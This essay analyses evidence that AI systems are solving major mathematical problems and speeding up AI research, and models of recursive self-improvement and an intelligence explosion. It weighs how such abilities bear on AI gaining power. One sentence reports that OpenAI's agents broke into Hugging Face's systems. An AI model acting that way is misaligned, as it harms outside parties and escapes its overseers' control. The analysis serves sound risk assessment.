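On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which are checked by computer, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* says mathematicians still have thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to go through, so most of the collection remains unread.

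It is harder to find out how much people contributed. The papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of them was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". There is also no public count of the problems the model failed to solve. At Astra's rate of 2 in 68, it would take about 24,000 problems to get 706 solutions. The unreleased model presumably did better than that, but outsiders can't tell how much better without a count of its failures.

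OpenAI used the same model on the Navier-Stokes problem, which it claimed in September to have solved. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites the Guardian's figures of $15 million and 10,000 AI systems for the effort, and describes the result as a solution to part of the problem. OpenAI had the proof translated into Lean. In November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), many people considered the result credible, but it had not been formally recognized.

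People may have supplied the main idea. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with OpenAI's Codex and with Claude. Buckmaster says that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following. OpenAI says it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, and it strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. If Buckmaster is right, the result shows what thousands of agents can do once somebody has found a promising approach, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found the approach themselves. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own.

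Formal verification can also delay publication. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster held back a result because the proof assistant Lean had not yet verified it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a second announcement on 20 November, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum

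ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. They study where it equals zero because the zeros help them estimate how often prime numbers occur. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of 1/2. Before 2026 mathematicians could show only that their real parts lie between 0 and 1. One of OpenAI's October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that their real parts are all below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

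Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

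- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. However, Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers, and that some tests were still running on 22 November. Con-leche does come with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and checkers written by other people agreed with it. For the proof to be wrong, all the checkers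 would have to share the same unnoticed flaw or have different flaws that happened to coincide.

The Clay Institute's rules demand more than this, namely publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided about the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

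Nearly everything known about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge, who is an expert in the field and an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He says he steered the search towards promising approaches over about six weeks. According to Huxiu, Claude proposed the central chain of steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

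An earlier attempt is consistent with that judgement. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the hypothesis, had produced only a lesser result about the zeros. At the time the company did not expect its methods to lead to a proof. Claude's later success could be due to Alpöge's guidance, a stronger model or both, and outsiders can't tell which without the records of the work.

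However credit for it is divided, the proof is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only reproduce what they have seen, because Claude had no complete proof to copy. It is still possible that the system only combined known techniques on an enormous scale, without any new idea. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains either. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human fully understands it.

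### Why mathematics may be a special case

Some critics deny that such a proof is much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and gain insight from it. Tao says in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, and compares it to strip-mining. The writer Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. These objections concern the proof's value to mathematicians. They have little bearing on domination, where what matters is whether AI systems can solve the problem.

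A more relevant reply is that mathematics suits training by reward unusually well, because a checker such as Lean can score any number of attempted proofs. The checker also allows a system to succeed by trying very often. Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof, and 10,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995 percent

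and the checker picks out the correct proof.

If the judge is instead a person or program that wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers, the result is very different. On average, the 10,000 attempts contain 10 good answers and 9,990 bad ones. The judge accepts the 10 good ones and about 100 bad ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven is right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the advantage depends on a nearly perfect judge. The longer the answer, the greater this dependence. A writer who averaged one uncorrected error per million lines would complete 17 million lines without a mistake about once in 24 million attempts.

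Another objection is that the method is expensive. If the Guardian's figures are right, the work on Navier-Stokes cost about $15 million, or $1,500 for each of the 10,000 AI systems. At that price nobody will use the method for ordinary office work. The cost is less reassuring about domination, because governments and large companies routinely spend far more on a single weapon or product, and the method may soon become cheap.

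### From proofs to politics, business and war

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, takes the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence is close. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, he wrote that many physicists would call building the atomic bomb simple homework by comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time AI safety advocate, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI considers the possibility that they are right, but also describes a world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

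Wang's comparison leaves out most of what made the bomb difficult. The physicists needed uranium, reactors, factories and tens of thousands of workers, and they had to learn from experiments that took months, whereas finding a proof takes only computing power. Seizing or running a country is more like building the bomb because it also takes people, materials and time, and it involves opponents who hide information and change their plans.

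Feedback is poorer too. A party can't fight the same election 10,000 times and keep the best result. A company may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and still not know how much of the result was luck. A general whose attack fails may not get a second attempt.

Some parts of business and war resemble mathematics. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, often within seconds, and the attacker can usually try again. Computers can also test software, chip designs and delivery schedules quickly and cheaply, at least in simulation. Success in mathematics is a reason to expect rapid progress on these tasks, and several of them would help a system trying to gain power.

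The results are much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. They would apply more widely if models could reliably tell good plans from bad ones where no checker exists. In METR's trial in November, the same month as the Riemann proof, its staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, which suggests that the best models were still bad at telling good plans from bad ones.

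## Records from inside AI companies on AI speeding up AI research

Some AI research can be checked quickly, as mathematics can. An engineer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, and a benchmark gives a new model a score. But no program can determine which of twenty ideas deserves a month of a company's computing power. Current models should therefore help a great deal with work that can be checked quickly and much less with the rest. The companies' internal records, which bear on the third step, pace, are the best evidence of the overall effect.

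On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Both findings can be true, because METR measured how fast a company's models were improving and OpenAI measured how often its agents failed at individual tasks.

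### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's text, which Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, figures on headcount and on spending on agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

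The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Part of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Anthropic itself had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA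 y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but some disagree.

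As researchers use up the easier ideas, a company needs more and more of some input, usually computing power, just to keep up its pace. METR therefore argues, in a text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that a marked acceleration would probably take remarkable growth in some other input. Having ruled out faster growth in training computation, METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, though with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

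Most of this help came from AI working as an assistant. Employees told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but this finding is tentative because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What outsiders can't check

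Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it said that they did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

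That reason may be sincere, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

The published figures also have weaknesses. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on work without them. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had gained 9 points a year while the best models in the industry gained 14, and that Anthropic then gained 17. Its new rate would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only 1.2 times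 the industry's.

METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the world. Since some omissions and biases could make the estimate too high and others too low, the range of 1.3 to 3 seems a fairer summary than 1.9.

The study's most dramatic but least reliable figure comes from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one employee does not produce an equal gain for the company.

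People can also work faster without producing much more of value, since they may use AI for quick extra jobs that they would otherwise have judged not worth doing. To separate these effects, METR (2026) asked technical workers about both the value and the speed of their work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts that the gain was even that large. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

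METR's independence is also open to question. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies provide access and free use of their models. METR has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants that access again. The finding may also have suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and might want investors to hear that its research had doubled in speed.

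METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on the danger from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and framing of the employee survey behind that section. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration then under way. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not looking to confirm its own forecast.

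### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's public statements moved in the same direction during 2026. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company said its acceleration due to AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling and was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. According to Mowshowitz, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 comes from the same series. Each card relies on data that only Anthropic holds, so the cards show how the company's opinion changed but don't independently confirm METR's result.

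A doubling also matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on safeguards for more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy.

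As a more direct measure of automation, Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those ratings overstated Claude's role by the same amount throughout, the percentages would be too high, but the increase might still be real.

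The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the progress, either. Watching a training run for faults takes many hours and can be done well without any new ideas, whereas a short conversation about what to train next may determine whether a year's work succeeds. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and contribute far less than a quarter of the improvement in the next model. It could also contribute more than a quarter, if the work it leads used to delay everyone else.

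### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled what this might mean for research. He stresses that the model is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to decide what to test, wait for the result and work out what it means. Kwa represents this with a standard formula from economics:

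research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and Kwa sets it at one half. If the amount of code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

That is the gain in what researchers get done. The company's overall progress also depends on computing power for its experiments, and faster programmers don't bring any more of it. Kwa takes a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

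research speed = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, 2.83^0.55 is 1.77. Eight times the code would make AI research less than twice as fast.

The result depends heavily on β. If researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time on coding, the same calculation gives 1.4, and if they spent 70 percent, it gives 2.2. The quality of the code matters as well. In an earlier METR study, programmers wrote more lines for each job when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the research speed-up to about 1.5. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's dependencies.

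However, the calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with the speed-up implied by METR's guess about AI's share, but the agreement is weak evidence because plausible assumptions give anything from 1.4 to 2.2.

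### OpenAI's uneven agents

OpenAI publishes more detail about its agents than Anthropic does. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

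The November report covers what agents do on their own. OpenAI calls the frontier "jagged", because the success rate, which had doubled to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, depends so much on the kind of work. These figures come from the report and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
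|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users (inference) | 25% |

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes her three hours, and she needs 20 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and she does the task herself whenever it fails, she spends just under two hours on average, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. At March's success rate of 23 percent, she would have worked only 1.1 times as fast. The success rates are real but the times are invented, and the calculation assumes that she can recognise a failure within the 20 minutes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour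 research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

Researchers at OpenAI have acted as if the agents were useful. At the company's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 or more. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. But researchers don't pay these prices themselves, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster science. OpenAI cautioned in September that its overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures of activity, because the tasks agents do worst would take up more of people's time and become the bottlenecks.

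OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by 1.7. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies about 1.2 times. These estimates are rough, since the questions were hypothetical and covered a short period, and people may judge such trades poorly, but both are far below twelvefold productivity.

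### Why the two companies' figures can differ

OpenAI's figure for progress in the models themselves is 16.4 index points a year, about 1.2 times Epoch's figure of 14. That ratio is well below the 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original, so even the small difference between its figure and Epoch's may not be real.

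The comparison is imperfect. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, when it may have been behind other companies. The 14 points describe the best models from any company, which are harder to outpace because another company takes the lead whenever the leader slows down. Anthropic's index also includes models that finished training as late as October. If the fastest progress came in those last few months, an index that ended earlier would mostly miss it.

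The gap may also reflect a real difference between the two companies. Anthropic may use its agents better or have found better training methods. In the summer, OpenAI paused some of its training after agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but a two-week delay can't explain much of the gap over a year.

OpenAI has since released another measure of its progress, log-perplexity, which is the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions on text held back from training. Lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that the number hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, and that the next internal model is better again. Progress at OpenAI also seems to have sped up recently.

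The measure covers only the first stage of training. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite a similar score, largely because of later training by reward. Scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Even if the improvement is real, the curve doesn't show how much of it came from AI assistance and how much from OpenAI's computing power, which has grown a lot since 2025.

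There is therefore a fairly strong case that AI has sped up AI research, but a much weaker one that it has doubled the speed. Several forecasters nevertheless brought their predicted dates forward after METR's study. Past acceleration doesn't show whether the process can sustain itself, which depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Ideas, judgement and two rejected papers

To do AI research without people, AI has to supply ideas as well as labour. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For one of them, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with every idea they named, and AI models had helped carry out those ideas.

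For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on the first stage of training described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety still credited people with all the ideas.

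A few people gave this testimony about their own work, and they may remember what they did better than what a tool did. The researchers also thought agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which directions are promising. One of them agreed he was still the better judge of ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole research process without relying on AI companies' own reporting. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not simply repeat the human researchers' answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors reviewed the two AI-written papers and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6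 Sol gave similar results.

The outcome fits what Anthropic and OpenAI report, which is that AI is much better at engineering than at research judgement. But two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both companies have since built stronger models. A larger trial with current models, in which the judges didn't know which papers came from people, would be better evidence about research judgement than another rise in the amount of code produced.

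## Mathematical models of AI improving itself

Whether recursive self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Economists have a model for working this out, though the idea of such an explosion is much older.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

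Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the next adds 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

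### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995 to explain how technology in general advances. Applied to AI, it follows the efficiency of the software, A. When A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing power. In the form that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, the model is essentially

growth rate of A = c × R^p × A^(−q)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent p captures the limits of working in parallel. If p is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent q captures how much harder ideas become to find. If q is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by 29 percent for the same effort.

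As long as people do the research, R grows only when the company hires. With these values of p and q, the company needs 78 percent more researchers after each doubling to maintain the same pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

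growth rate of A = c × A^(p − q)

Growth accelerates if p exceeds q. If q exceeds p, growth slows down, even though AI does all the work and the company can run more and more of it. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, each takes about 7 percent longer. The table counts time in units of the first doubling:

| Doublings of A | Total improvement | Time if p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | Time if p = 0.5, q = 0.6 |
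|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| 40 | about a trillion-fold | 14.0 | 209 |

In the accelerating case, every ten doublings take half as long as the previous ten, so each doubling takes about 0.933 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 1 / (1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. At that point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

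The two cases hardly differ at the start, so someone with noisy measurements of the first few doublings could not tell which one was under way. In the slowing case, the software also becomes a thousand times as efficient before efficiency in the other case reaches infinity.

For a claim about the next few years, the length of the first doubling can matter more than whether p exceeds q. A thousandfold improvement takes almost four years in the accelerating case if the first doubling takes six months, but only 14 months in the slowing case if the first doubling takes one month. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore also models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also draw on models of self-improvement.

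### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

The formula gives an infinite result because it adds up ever shorter doublings, with no limit on how short they can get or how high A can go. In reality, both have limits. If training a model takes 10^26 operations, software can't make it more than 10^26 times as efficient, because training would then take less than one operation. The formula passes this point after 86 doublings, shortly before it reaches infinity at fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

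Time would probably run short much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a frontier model from scratch takes months. If the first doubling takes six months, then under the formula the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings and to a week after 47.

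Progress could be fast even with a minimum generation time, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last. Growth could outpace any exponential for a while without becoming infinite in a finite time. The paper also notes that economists' models often treat A as efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. These models may be too cautious, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. They also leave open how much a million more copies of a mediocre researcher would achieve.

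### Thinking and experiments

The equation so far leaves out the computing power that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether thinking and computing power are complements or substitutes.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and AI then lets it do a thousand times as much thinking as before. If thinking and experiments are complements, like pilots and planes, the company still learns only what it can from 100 experiments a month, and most of the extra thinking is wasted. If they are substitutes, the extra thinking partly replaces chips, because the AI researchers use it to choose better experiments, make them smaller and learn more from each result.

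Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on computing power K and thinking L, research effort is

R = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

L and K are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose L rises a thousandfold while K stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and raising L further would not take it beyond that. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold.

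Where σ is below 1, an explosion therefore requires q to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. Where σ is above 1, the original condition that p exceeds q still applies.

They estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A σ above 1 means that companies increased their computing power per employee more than in proportion to this change in relative prices, which would make computing power and employees substitutes.

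But better models also need bigger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the best models, they got a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make thinking and experiments perfect complements. The estimates conflict because each unit of computing power got cheaper while an experiment near the size of the best models got more expensive.

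The data can't show which is right. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade could.

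Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more confident that AI self-improvement can keep accelerating without additional chips. They argue from past data that it could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They accept that long training runs and compute-intensive experiments could slow it, but find possible workarounds, such as more efficient algorithms that reduce the compute both require.

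In Whitfill and Wu's second version, reducing the compute that experiments need doesn't help. An algorithm that halves it also halves the compute needed for training, so the best models become larger in effective terms and the experiments have to grow with them. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If AI became steadily better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, Eth and Davidson's view would be much better supported.

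### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of it. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff or computing power, is

(p/q) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

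The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate p/q by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, on the boundary between the two worked cases. They take a factor of 6.5 for the last term from Epoch's data, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For that doubling to roughly double research effort as well, each point has to raise effort by about 15 percent.

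Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added to programmers' productivity by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, estimates of how much AI helped programmers were not clearly above zero. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came over the 16 points, each point added ln(4) / 16, or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out such an acceleration soon.

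The conclusion depends on both the required productivity gain and the actual one. The paper lists several estimates of how fast AI software improves, ranging up to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still triple, p/q rises to 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7 percent a point. A fourfold productivity gain would then be enough. But if staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be 4 percent a point, and the loop would fall short even with the tenfold figure.

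Ramez Naam, the technology writer who compared benchmark trends with agents' real work, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Much of the difference could come from how useful each side thinks AI is to researchers. Under Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, Naam's range would mean that AI had made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, instead of four times. Such a low figure would be easier to believe if agents do much worse on real jobs than on tests.

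### When AI speeds up only part of the work

The growth equation assumed that R rises in step with A, which requires AI to do every part of the research. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast, however cheap AI became. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software, cheaper AI labour and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stops shrinking, people become the bottleneck. The paper leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking.

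Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software. AI may be best at improving the parts that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code would only double the speed. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the other parts. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so better methods might achieve little without more chips.

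A self-sustaining loop could also improve AI unevenly, because it needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms to keep going. Models might improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work whose results nobody can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that improved all its other abilities.

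A company with better models can earn more revenue and spend it on chips and data, which can relieve some of these shortages. This economic loop is already operating, but it is slower than a purely software one because it requires building data centres. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

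### Thorstad's case against the singularity

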